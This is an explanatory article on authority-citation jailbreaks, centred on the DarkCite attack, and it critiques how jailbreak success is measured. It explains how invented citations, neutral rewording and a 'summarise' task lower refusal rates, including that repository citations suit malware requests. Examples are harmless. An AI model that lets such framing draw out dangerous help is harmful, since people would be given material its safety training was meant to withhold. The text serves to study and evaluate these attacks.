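# How citations to papers, code repositories and news sources weaken AI models' refusals

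## What an authority-citation jailbreak is

An authority-citation jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as a request for working malware, by presenting the request as drawn from, or supported by, a cited source. The source can be a research paper, a code repository, an encyclopedia entry or a news article. The citation can also be invented, with the correct form but referring to a work that does not exist. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) named the attack in *The Dark Side of Trust* and reported that it worked on both commercial models and models that anyone can download.

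On the face of it, this jailbreak should not work, because citing a paper does not make a dangerous answer less dangerous or prove anything about who is asking.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages, and it learns to refuse in the later ones. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that comes mostly from the internet. It may learn anything in that text, including things its developer would prefer it never to repeat. Later stages, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its guide to attacks on AI systems, shape which of those things the model says. In supervised fine-tuning, people write ideal answers to sample questions, and the model trains on them. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a separate reward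 model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of the sample questions ask for harmful things, and the preferred answer to those is a refusal.

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones the training covered, but it doesn't delete what the model learned earlier. Attackers look for wordings that make a refusal less likely.

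Each company decides what its models should refuse. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what the developer allows, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers do this largely through a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. When instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, they are ranked by what *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. A journal article is not an instruction from any of the three, so under rules like these, citing one should not by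 itself make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

Many services also use separate classifiers to check the user's message or the model's answer. These filters catch some of what training misses, but NIST warns that attackers can fool them too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any quoted document in a single stream of text. NIST traces many of these systems' security weaknesses to the lack of separation between them.

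A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In a survey of the field, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences. They also ran some of them, and their results suggest that a model that refuses plain harmful requests may still comply under a jailbreak. An undefended system built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful help on 3.67% of undisguised harmful requests. On a different set of requests, under nine known jailbreaks, it gave harmful help 34% of the time on average, and 76% under the most effective attack.

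NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Others exploit mismatched generalization, using a form, such as a cipher, that the model understands but safety training never covered. The citation attack could fit either category. Training rewards ordinary, useful tasks such as summarising a source, which may conflict with refusal. Or perhaps safety training included few harmful requests that looked like a bibliography.

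### The request, the source and the task

Every authority-citation jailbreak has a request, a cited source, and a task that links the two. To take a harmless example, suppose a user wants to know how long to boil an egg. Instead of asking directly, the user gives the author, title and journal of an article on egg cookery and asks the model to summarise its method. The request is for the boiling time, the source is the article, and the task is to summarise it. Other prompts ask the model to explain or continue the source.

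This prompt doesn't include the article's text, so any boiling time the model gives comes from its training. If the user made the article up, there is no method to summarise. Either way, a model that gives the time has answered the original question and presented the answer as a summary.

Yang and colleagues write the altered prompt as a pair, Q′ = (Q, C), where Q is the request and C the citation. This notation omits the task, although their prompts include one. A user who adds a citation usually changes the task as well, from "tell me how" to "summarise how". If the model then answers, either the citation or the milder verb may be the reason. Telling them apart takes an experiment that holds the task fixed and varies only the source.

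A user's claim to be an expert works differently from a citation. Users who write that they are nurses are making a claim about themselves. A model that gives way to this claim shows user agreement, the tendency to accept what the user asserts, which researchers often call sycophancy. A citation refers to a third party, and a model that gives way to it shows source deference, the tendency to accept or follow what a prompt attributes to an external source. A model could easily show one tendency without the other. For example, it might disregard a stranger's job title but go along with a journal reference, even though both are just words the stranger typed.

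Indirect prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a web page that the model fetches, is a separate attack. NIST explains that in this attack a third party tampers with material the model will read, and the user is often the victim. In a citation attack, the user is the attacker, and the cited source contains no instructions and need not exist. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. The two attacks are most similar in retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A planted document could then seem authoritative without the user doing anything.

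### From source credibility to citation attacks

Psychologists have found that people tend to accept information from credible, authoritative sources. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) built on that research by testing language models in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*. The three models they tested accepted false statements more readily when the text was styled as a blog than as a tweet, more readily still as a news report, and most readily as a research paper.

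That study was not an attempt to get past refusals. In November 2024, Yang and colleagues made one with DarkCite, a system that picks a source type to suit each harmful request and invents a matching citation. In 2025, the Paper Summary Attack replaced the bare reference with a whole document that contains the request. Research on factual questions also continued. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that adding a citation, real or invented, raised the rate of false answers in all seven models tested.

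Studies of false statements give only limited support to studies of refusal, because accepting a false claim about water is a factual mistake, not a failure to decline a harmful request as trained. A model could accept everything in a paper as true and still decline to explain it. Bian and colleagues' work makes it plausible that a citation would weaken refusals, but only tests on requests that models normally refuse can establish that it does.

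### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually test a jailbreak by applying it to a fixed set of harmful requests and sending each result to the model under attack, called the target model. A judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, then labels each answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of requests that produce an answer the judge labels harmful.

Yang and colleagues used two sets of requests: AdvBench, which contains 520, and HEx-PHI, from which they took ten in each of eleven risk categories. AdvBench is still in use; Mia and colleagues ran their nine jailbreaks on its first 50 entries. A single percentage over a set like this can be misleading. Some AdvBench entries are the same request in slightly different words, so the set amounts to fewer than 520 separate tests. Other sets include requests that hardly call for refusal. In *Comparison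 requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that another team had published as harmful, and found a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They considered only one of the ten requests in the set's political category a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, so answering the other nine is not much of a safety failure.

The choice of judge can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. The crudest judge is a text match, which scores an answer as a success unless it opens with a stock refusal phrase. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a model that was asked for an advertisement promoting something dangerous and instead wrote a warning against it. The text match scored the warning as a jailbreak because it did not open with a stock phrase. Judge models also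 make mistakes, such as counting an off-topic answer as a success because it begins with "Certainly". For one attack, changing only the judge model moved the reported success rate from 6% to 88%. Davis and colleagues propose a method in which a model first infers, from the answer alone, what question it answers. This method cut the spread between judges from 82 percentage points to 12, but it missed some real successes.

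Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study should expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take a judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%. A true rate of 60% comes out as 62%, which is close enough. A true rate of 10% comes out as 27%.

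The share of false alarms may also differ between conditions, and citation attacks seem especially prone to this problem. A judge is unlikely to mistake a flat refusal for harm, but it may flag a summary of a paper on a dangerous subject even if the summary contains nothing usable. Yang and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as their judge, and *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. A citation could therefore raise the reported rate partly by changing what the harmless answers look like. The obvious remedy is to check the judge by hand. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers labelled 80 answers themselves, deliberately favouring hard cases, and agreed with their judge model's verdict on harm 91% of the time.

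An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 30%, three tries all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one succeeds about 66% of the time. The reported rate more than doubles, although the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. With 392 independent tries, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

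Readers also can't convert an average success rate for one try into a rate for several tries without knowing the success rate of each request, which researchers seldom publish. If the average is 30% because every request has a 30% chance of succeeding, about 66% will succeed within three tries. If it is 30% because 30 requests in a hundred always succeed and the other 70 never do, the rate after three tries is still 30%.

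A fair control therefore sends the plain request as many times as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and no jailbreak, and 83% of them got at least one answer the judge counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study scored 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge.

Yang and colleagues define the attack success rate as harmful responses divided by total responses, but in practice they count a citation attack as successful if any of three tries works. They sent the plain requests only once. This mismatch has little effect on the comparison between citation attacks and plain requests, since a plain request that works 1% of the time on one try would work at least once in three tries about 3% of the time. It is a bigger problem when both rates are well above zero, as they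 are in comparisons between jailbreaks.

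## How a bare citation changes the answer

DarkCite, a system from Yang and colleagues, tests the simplest form of the citation attack, which uses an invented reference and no source text. In the main experiment, four chat models gave no harmful answers to a set of plain requests. After DarkCite rewrote the requests, the models gave harmful answers to 66% of them on average, according to a judge model.

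The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the citation may account for only part of it. Some of the answers may also be of little use.

### How DarkCite builds a prompt

DarkCite starts by choosing a source type. It sorts the request into a narrow risk type, because broad categories of harm overlap, and then a classifier (a language model with a tailored prompt) picks the kind of source that suits that risk. Yang and colleagues describe the choice as a score for each pairing of a risk type R with a source type C:

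f(R, C) = w₁Φ₁(R, C) + w₂Φ₂(R, C)

Here Φ₁ measures how common the risky subject is in pre-training text from that kind of source, Φ₂ measures how often citing that kind of source has worked on similar requests, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. DarkCite cites the kind of source with the highest score. Suppose the subject were baking and both weights were 0.5. If research papers had values of 0.1 and 0.5, and blogs had 0.4 and 0.4, papers would score 0.30 and blogs 0.40, so DarkCite would cite a blog.

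The second measure may give DarkCite an advantage in its own tests. Yang and colleagues compared source types on AdvBench and then used it again for the main experiment, so the classifier may have used earlier results for the same requests.

Next, an attacker model writes the reference. Yang and colleagues used Baichuan-13B, which they ran locally, and GPT-4o, which they accessed online. The attacker model reduces the request to a neutral description of its topic, then invents a correctly formatted reference with a title on that topic. If the title doesn't match the request, nothing leads the target model to connect the source with the information the attacker wants, and the attack may fail.

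DarkCite then inserts the topic and the reference into a fixed prompt that asks what the source contains and briefly vouches for the reference. Llama Guard 3 judges the target model's answer. An attacker only needs to be able to send the target model messages and read its replies.

### The main result

The main experiment tested Meta's Llama-2 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. DarkCite had three tries at each request, and answers were limited to 512 tokens, which is under 400 words.

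Yang and colleagues compared these results with plain requests and with six earlier jailbreaks, including the three in the table below. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites the prompt after each failure. ArtPrompt draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Persuasion prompts phrase the request using one of 40 persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Tries per request | Llama-2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku | Average |
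|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 5 | 22% | 54% | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| ArtPrompt | 7 | 20% | 78% | 32% | 0% | 33% |
| Persuasion prompts | up to 120 | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 61% |
| DarkCite | 3 | 76% | 97% | 83% | 6–9% | 66% |

The other three figures add up to 256, so an average that rounds to 66% leaves between 6% and 9% for Claude 3 Haiku. The average hides large differences between models, since GPT-3.5 complied almost every time and Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever did. Llama-3 8B, a later model from the makers of Llama-2, complied with 45% of requests when Yang and colleagues tested it without added defences.

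DarkCite had a success rate of 66% within three tries, compared with 61% within 120 tries for persuasion prompts, though on GPT-4 it was five percentage points behind. If every request were equally hard, these rates would mean about 30% per try for DarkCite and less than 1% for persuasion prompts. Requests differ a good deal in difficulty, so the true gap per try is probably much smaller.

Repeated tries can't explain DarkCite's result on Llama-2. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to the same model. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, at a common default setting for randomness, every request got at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase. A stricter judge model, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted half of the requests as successes. Even allowing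 for the different judges, that is well below the 76% that DarkCite reached in three tries. It is closer to the 68% that persuasion prompts reached in up to 120 tries, so repetition may explain a good part of their success on this model.

The ranking of attacks is less reliable than the gap between DarkCite and plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues ran their own version of persuasion prompts with five techniques instead of 40, and it scored 22% on Llama-2 under the stricter judge. They also compared two other attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One attack led by 32 points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after they changed how many answers each attack could collect and how one of them searched for prompts. Because settings can shift results this much, a five-point lead is weak evidence that one attack is better.

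### A rerun on two older models

Only one other team appears to have published a rerun of DarkCite. In *Comparative Analysis of Jailbreaking Techniques for Large Language Models*, Vellosillo, Garcia-Fornes and colleagues tested it on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2 70B, a larger version of the Llama-2 that Yang and colleagues used. They asked each model 390 questions in thirteen categories, both without a citation and with each of four source types. They judged the answers by first matching text for refusals, then using a language model called ChatGLM.

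In tests by Vellosillo and colleagues, DarkCite raised the success rate from 43% to 59% on Vicuna and from 31% to 49% on Llama-2 70B. These gains are much smaller than the 76 points that Yang and colleagues found on Llama-2 7B. The difference must be partly due to measurement, because Vellosillo and colleagues averaged over source types and did not score by the best of several tries. They also used milder questions, which left less room for citations to raise the success rate.

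Most people would call some of the thirteen categories harmful, but in others, such as health and financial advice, a refusal is mostly a precaution. The results for the two models look very different when the two kinds of category are averaged separately.

| Model and type of question | Plain question | With DarkCite |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, privacy | 31% | 62% |
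| Vicuna-7B: the other seven categories | 54% | 58% |
| Llama-2 70B: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, privacy | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-2 70B: the other seven categories | 46% | 80% |

On Llama-2 70B, the citation attack did not raise the success rate on the plainly harmful questions. Its whole gain came from the other categories, above all legal opinions (from 30% to 99%) and health questions (from 35% to 99%). A model that won't give a stranger legal advice can reasonably summarise a legal article, so it is hard to see much of a safety failure there. The pattern was reversed on Vicuna, where DarkCite doubled the success rate on the harmful questions.

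Vellosillo and colleagues suggest that larger models may defer more to authority. Two models are too few to support this, especially since Vicuna and Llama-2 70B differ in safety training as well as size. The rerun does support the narrower point that an overall success rate can rise a lot without the model becoming any more likely to help with crime.

Nobody seems to have published a test of DarkCite on models released in 2025 or 2026, so its success rate against current models is unknown. It is probably lower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, retested eleven jailbreaks on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones. It is unclear how far that trend applies to invented citations.

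### The missing control

DarkCite adds a citation, softens the task, and replaces the original wording with a neutral topic. A comparison with the plain request can't show which of these changes weakened the model's refusals.

Separating them would take three prompts. With egg cookery standing in for the harmful subject, they might be:

- a direct question about how long to boil an egg;
- an instruction to summarise the usual methods for timing a boiled egg;
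- the same instruction, with the methods attributed to an invented journal article.

The effect of the citation is the difference in success rate between the "summarise" prompt with a citation and the same prompt without one. Yang and colleagues report no version without a citation among their main results, and Vellosillo and colleagues compare DarkCite only with direct questions. These results don't show how much of the 76% success rate on Llama-2 comes from the citation. If the summary prompt alone would have succeeded 70% of the time, the citation adds six percentage points and DarkCite is mainly a rewording attack, but the citation adds 66 points if the prompt alone would have succeeded only 10% of the time.

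Even this control would not completely isolate the effect of authority, because an invented reference also rewords the request. A title like "Boiling Times for Hens' Eggs" names a subject without asking for anything, and that may affect the answer more than the journal's name does. A stricter test would keep the title but remove every sign of a publication, for instance by presenting it as the heading of the user's own notes.

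Yang and colleagues' comparison of source types helps somewhat because the task stays roughly the same. If models comply more for a journal article than for a tweet, the word "summarise" can't explain the difference. But a tweet is still a source, so the comparison can't show how models would behave without one.

### Framing with no source cited

Other researchers have lowered refusal rates through framing alone. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four recent models to write fallacious replies to 80 claims, such as that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. The replies had to use whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), an ad hominem attack (criticising the speaker), or a red herring (changing the subject). When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% of requests and GPT-5.5 refused 32.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused none.

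Kanke then cast the model as a debate coach preparing examples for students. Claude's refusal rate fell to 0.6% and GPT-5.5's to zero, although no prompt cited a source.

Claude and GPT-5.5 rarely refused, even without a cover story, when another prompt defined the three fallacies and let the model pick one. Claude refused 0.8% of these requests and GPT-5.5 refused 1.3%. Claude tended to pick ad hominem, usually with a disclaimer, even though it had refused most direct requests for ad hominem attacks. Other framings increased refusals. When the user claimed to be running a political campaign, GPT-5.5 refused every request that named a fallacy, and Claude refused 85.2%. The claims themselves made much less difference. Across all models and prompts, the average refusal rate ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%, depending on the claim.

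DeflectBench is limited as evidence about DarkCite. A bad argument about football is very different from the requests in AdvBench. Under the coach framing, the models also named the fallacy in at least 89% of their answers, which makes the result closer to a lesson than to propaganda. Kanke also cautions that the framings vary several things at once, including the model's role, the output format and the user's stated intent. DeflectBench therefore shows that framing matters a great deal, but it can't identify which part of the framing is responsible, and DarkCite has the same problem.

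Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, came closer to the experiment that DarkCite lacks. They had a model change one feature of each request for help with research misconduct, then gave both versions to eight models. Of 200 requests, they kept the 116 whose rewrites changed the intended feature but none of the others they had linked to refusal.

Changing the task had the largest effect. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when an instruction to do something became a question about whether doing it was acceptable. Some of that rise may come from the scoring, since a model can answer the question by saying the action is wrong, and the judge presumably would not count that as help. With the task unchanged, stating the facts the user wanted to conceal raised refusals from 49% to 65%.

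Stating a respectable purpose had a much weaker effect. Across the benchmark, the refusal rate was about seven percentage points lower for requests to improve a document than for comparable requests to mislead people. When Meguimtsop and Acuna changed only the stated purpose, the refusal rate fell from 44% to 41%. This test used 13 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6, so it can't distinguish a small effect from none. Still, it suggests that a scholarly tone alone may help an attacker less than the DeflectBench figures imply.

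The same experiments suggest that a citation may not have to fool the model. In separate conversations, Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct. The models said yes for 91% of the most disguised requests, but refused only 33% of them when the user simply made the request. A model might likewise summarise an invented paper on a dangerous subject even though it would identify the request as harmful if asked.

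None of this measures how much of DarkCite's success comes from rewording. But if framing alone can change refusal rates by more than 30 points in 2026 models, DarkCite without the citation could plausibly achieve much of the full attack's success. Until someone tests this, the 76% on Llama-2 is best read as the combined effect of a reworded request, a milder task and an invented source.

### What a successful answer contains

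When the cited paper doesn't exist, the model may give accurate information or write something that only sounds like the paper. Llama Guard checks whether answers fall into categories of unsafe content, so it can flag a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into five groups: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. If the question is how to hard-boil an egg, a rejective answer declines to help, an irrelevant one might explain how hens lay eggs, an unhelpful one might say to heat the egg until it is done, and an incorrect one might recommend forty seconds in boiling water. A successful answer gives a workable time and method. A judge that looks for the right subject and a cooperative tone could easily pass the unhelpful and incorrect answers too. Liu and colleagues found that a widely used method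 with GPT-4 as the judge overstated success rates by an average of 27%.

Huang and colleagues hand-labelled 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under various jailbreaks, excluding any that contained a stock refusal phrase. Their figures imply that only 73 of the answers (22%) fully addressed the original question. A judging method that relied on Llama Guard identified none of the 73. Another published method identified 72, but it also counted as successes 233 of the 257 answers that people had marked as failures.

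It is therefore hard to predict whether any error in DarkCite's results makes them too high or too low. Llama Guard missed successful attacks in Huang and colleagues' test, but it marked many harmless answers as unsafe in *MultiBreak*. Overcounting seems the bigger concern because Llama Guard flagged most of the answers from three of DarkCite's four target models.

Changing the task also creates false successes. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. Their text match counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, but the stricter judge counted 2.7%. In a check of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request into English, because the model had treated the prompt as a translation exercise. A model could similarly treat a DarkCite prompt as an exercise in writing abstracts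 and produce a bland summary with no usable information. One answer that Yang and colleagues print as a success is close to this. As printed, it names the general stages of a crime without explaining how to carry out any of them.

Huang and colleagues check whether an answer is complete, but not whether it is true. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) try to check both in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their method breaks an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence about each one, checks that the order is workable, and then estimates whether someone could follow the procedure. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled answers that earlier judges had counted as successes.

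Wu and colleagues also tested judges on 154 answers from models that deliberately gave false information instead of refusing. Five existing methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers. Wu and colleagues' own method did better but was still unreliable, accepting 42%. They did not verify that every answer was false, so some of the acceptances may have been correct.

In another test, they took 137 ordinary how-to guides and moved some steps ahead of the steps they depended on. StrongREJECT is a common scoring method that rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and its result changed for only 1.5% of the guides it had originally passed. Most jailbreak requests in Wu and colleagues' sample of multi-step answers asked for instructions, so a scoring method that ignores the order of steps can miss a serious flaw.

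Whether a false answer should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. Wu and colleagues treat it as a failure of the model's safety policy even if the instructions would not work, which is the relevant standard for testing whether citations weaken refusals. An estimate of real-world danger should count only instructions that would work. But developers can't rely on models' mistakes to make jailbreaks harmless. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

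## Which kinds of source have the largest effect

In DarkCite's tests, citing a research paper or a code repository weakened refusals more than citing a news article, a blog or a social media post. Yang and colleagues compared these sources on AdvBench, using both open and commercial models. The order changed with the topic. In their main example, malware requests, citing GitHub, a site where programmers share code, weakened refusals more than citing a research paper or Wikipedia.

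The overall ranking is probably based on enough data. If the comparison used all 520 AdvBench requests, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. The ranking within each topic is based on far fewer requests, and Yang and colleagues' explanation for it has even less support.

### The training-text explanation

Yang and colleagues think the order changes because different kinds of source cover different topics in the models' training data. If GitHub repositories discuss malware more often than encyclopedia entries do, citing a repository makes text about malware a more likely continuation, perhaps more likely than a refusal. If they are right, a citation has more effect when that kind of source often covers the topic of the request.

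Yang and colleagues searched six public datasets, one each for news, books, social media, GitHub, Wikipedia and research papers. For each of ten risk types, they listed about 30 keywords and counted the entries in each dataset that contained at least one. They compared these counts with attack success rates on Llama-2 and concluded that skew in the training text causes the differences in attack success.

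The counts are too crude to support that conclusion. The malware keywords include "code", "security" and "infection". A repository of harmless software will often contain the word "code", so this keyword alone could put GitHub at the top of the malware count. "Infection" would also match many medical texts.

The length of an entry also affects whether it contains a keyword. The research-paper dataset seems, from its name, to contain only titles, while each entry in the GitHub dataset is a whole file. Suppose that one word in every thousand is a keyword in both. A ten-word title then has a 1% chance of containing a keyword, and a 1,000-word file has a 63% chance. GitHub would seem to have much more dangerous material, even though the keywords were no more common there.

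It is also unclear whether a source's effect should depend on the share of its text that covers the topic, which Yang and colleagues use, or on the total amount. For example, a training set might contain a million news articles, of which 1% are about baking, and a thousand blog posts, of which 20% are. Baking is much more typical of the blogs, but the set contains 10,000 news articles about it and only 200 blog posts. The explanation doesn't establish whether a model trained on this set should defer more to a blog or to a newspaper about baking. The datasets are also only stand-ins for the training text of the models under attack, whose developers have not published it.

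A simpler explanation for the malware result is that malware is software, and people go to repositories for software. A request that mentions a repository may look like an ordinary programming task, and the later stages of a chat model's training include many such tasks. That would make GitHub citations effective even if malware were rare on GitHub.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could train two small models on text that differs only in which kind of source usually covers baking, then teach both to refuse questions about baking. If Yang and colleagues are right, citing a blog should weaken refusals more in the model whose training text about baking came mostly from blogs.

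### Why DarkCite's success does not confirm it

Yang and colleagues weighted topic share at 0.1 and past success at 0.9 in the score that DarkCite uses to choose a source.

With these weights, topic share hardly counts. In the baking example from the previous section, research papers had a topic share of 0.1 and a past success of 0.5, and blogs had 0.4 for both. Equal weights favoured the blog. The actual weights reverse the choice:

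- research papers: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46
- blogs: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.40

Both measures run from 0 to 1, so topic share can add at most 0.1 to a score. A source whose past success is more than about 11 percentage points above another's always scores higher, even if the topic never appears in its text.

This makes the reasoning circular. If citing papers worked for some unrelated reason, such as their long, descriptive titles, past attacks that cited papers would still have succeeded. The score would then favour papers, and DarkCite would cite them and succeed again, even if the training-text explanation were wrong. A fair test would choose sources by topic share alone and check whether they work better than sources chosen at random. Yang and colleagues report no such test.

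DarkCite's attacker model receives a written list that assigns topics to nine kinds of source, and the list puts malware under a kind other than code repositories. Several topics appear under two kinds. Four of the nine kinds (technical reports, white papers, government reports and blogs) have no counterpart among the six datasets, so the keyword counts can't have supplied a topic share for them. DarkCite's overall success rate is therefore poor evidence that malware requests work best with GitHub citations.

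### Ten requests per category

Yang and colleagues also compared source types on HEx-PHI, using four models and ten requests per risk category. Ten requests per category can show that an attack works but are too few to rank several source types.

Suppose a citation attack succeeds on seven requests out of ten. The Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of true rates that fit a small count, is

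(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. If another kind of source succeeds on four of the ten, its interval runs from about 17% to 69%, and the two overlap a lot.

Using the same ten requests for both sources makes the comparison somewhat sharper, but not enough to rule out chance. In the best case, every request that worked with the weaker source also worked with the stronger one, so the sources differ on only three requests. If the sources were equally effective, all three would favor the same source a quarter of the time. By this test, one source would have to work on at least six more of the ten requests than the other to meet the usual 5% standard. Pooling the four models would give 40 results for each source, but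 still from only ten requests.

Picking the best source in each category is also unreliable, because the top source often scores highest by chance. If six kinds of source all had a true success rate of 50%, and their results were independent, the best of the six would succeed in seven or more of ten attempts about two-thirds of the time. The "best source" would therefore differ from topic to topic even if topic made no difference.

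Scoring by the best of three tries can also hide real differences between sources. If one source works 50% of the time on a single try and another works 70% of the time, their success rates within three tries are 87.5% and 97.3%, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 10.

The malware result is still plausible, and a few hundred malware requests would be enough to check it.

### False claims in different styles

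Studies of factual claims offer another way to rank sources. The experiment by Bian, Liu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, appeared in two versions in 2023. The earlier version, *A Drop of Ink may Make a Million Think*, tested ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model. The later version added Vicuna.

Bian and colleagues started with 20 false statements, such as that a day has 24.5 hours. They had ChatGPT present each one as a tweet, a blog post, a news report and a research paper, and then edited out any hint that the text was fictional. The models read one text at a time and answered nine questions about each statement, some about the statement itself and others about things that followed from it.

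In the earlier version, ChatGPT's accuracy on direct questions fell from 98% to 35% when it was given a false text, and Alpaca's fell from 88% to 34%. The four styles ranked in the same order as in the later version, with research papers lowering accuracy the most and tweets the least.

In one exception, Alpaca did better on the questions furthest from the false statement after reading a research paper than after reading a news report. Bian and colleagues suggest this is because the papers presented their claims more carefully.

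That exception points to a weakness in the design. The models read whole texts instead of labels, and the papers were much longer than the tweets and gave more supporting detail. For the claim that water is toxic, the tweet mostly announced a discovery, while the paper discussed the chemistry of the molecule. A model could have followed the paper because it came from a better source, gave reasons, or repeated the claim more often. To isolate the effect of the source, Bian and colleagues would have needed to put different labels on the same text.

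In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models opinions on debate topics, such as whether schools should abandon uniforms, written in the style of tweets, forum posts, speeches and research papers. The style affected Vicuna and Alpaca less than it had in the experiment with false statements.

In a much larger study of medical claims, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing invented medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The information appeared in hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. Here too, the models accepted false information from doctors more readily than from social media, as Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments raised acceptance overall, while most other fallacies lowered it, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability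 to Medical Misinformation*. As before, the form of the text changed along with its source, and a medical assistant is supposed to rely on documents like discharge notes.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) provides the cleanest ranking of sources. It kept the information the same and changed only the name of its source, testing 13 open models from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3).

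Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, so that the models could not know the right answers from training. They made 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables by changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth. The altered values were about as plausible to the models as the originals. They gave each model both tables and a multiple-choice question about that detail, and ran every pair in both orders because many models tend to choose a table by its position.

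The sources were fictional too, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a real newspaper. The fictional sources included government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users with handles made of random words and digits.

Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of the sources as

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer. Suppose two tables disagree about when a museum opened, and a model gives each date 50% when neither table has a source. If it gives table A's date 70% once table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, SP is +20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for one of the dates.

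All 13 models preferred information with a source to information marked as having none. Overall, they preferred government sources most, then newspapers, with people and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both people and social media users. Each model also ranked sources consistently. For example, a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to people also preferred government to people.

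The order held up when Schuster and colleagues changed the answer labels, reworded the instructions or made the sources less prominent, although the last change weakened the preferences. Eleven models also kept the same order when they were allowed to say that the question couldn't be answered. Most seldom used this option, even though they had no good way to tell which table was right.

All the models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To check whether large numbers alone caused this preference, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. Bian and colleagues had found that follower counts made no difference, but they tested opinions and used older models.

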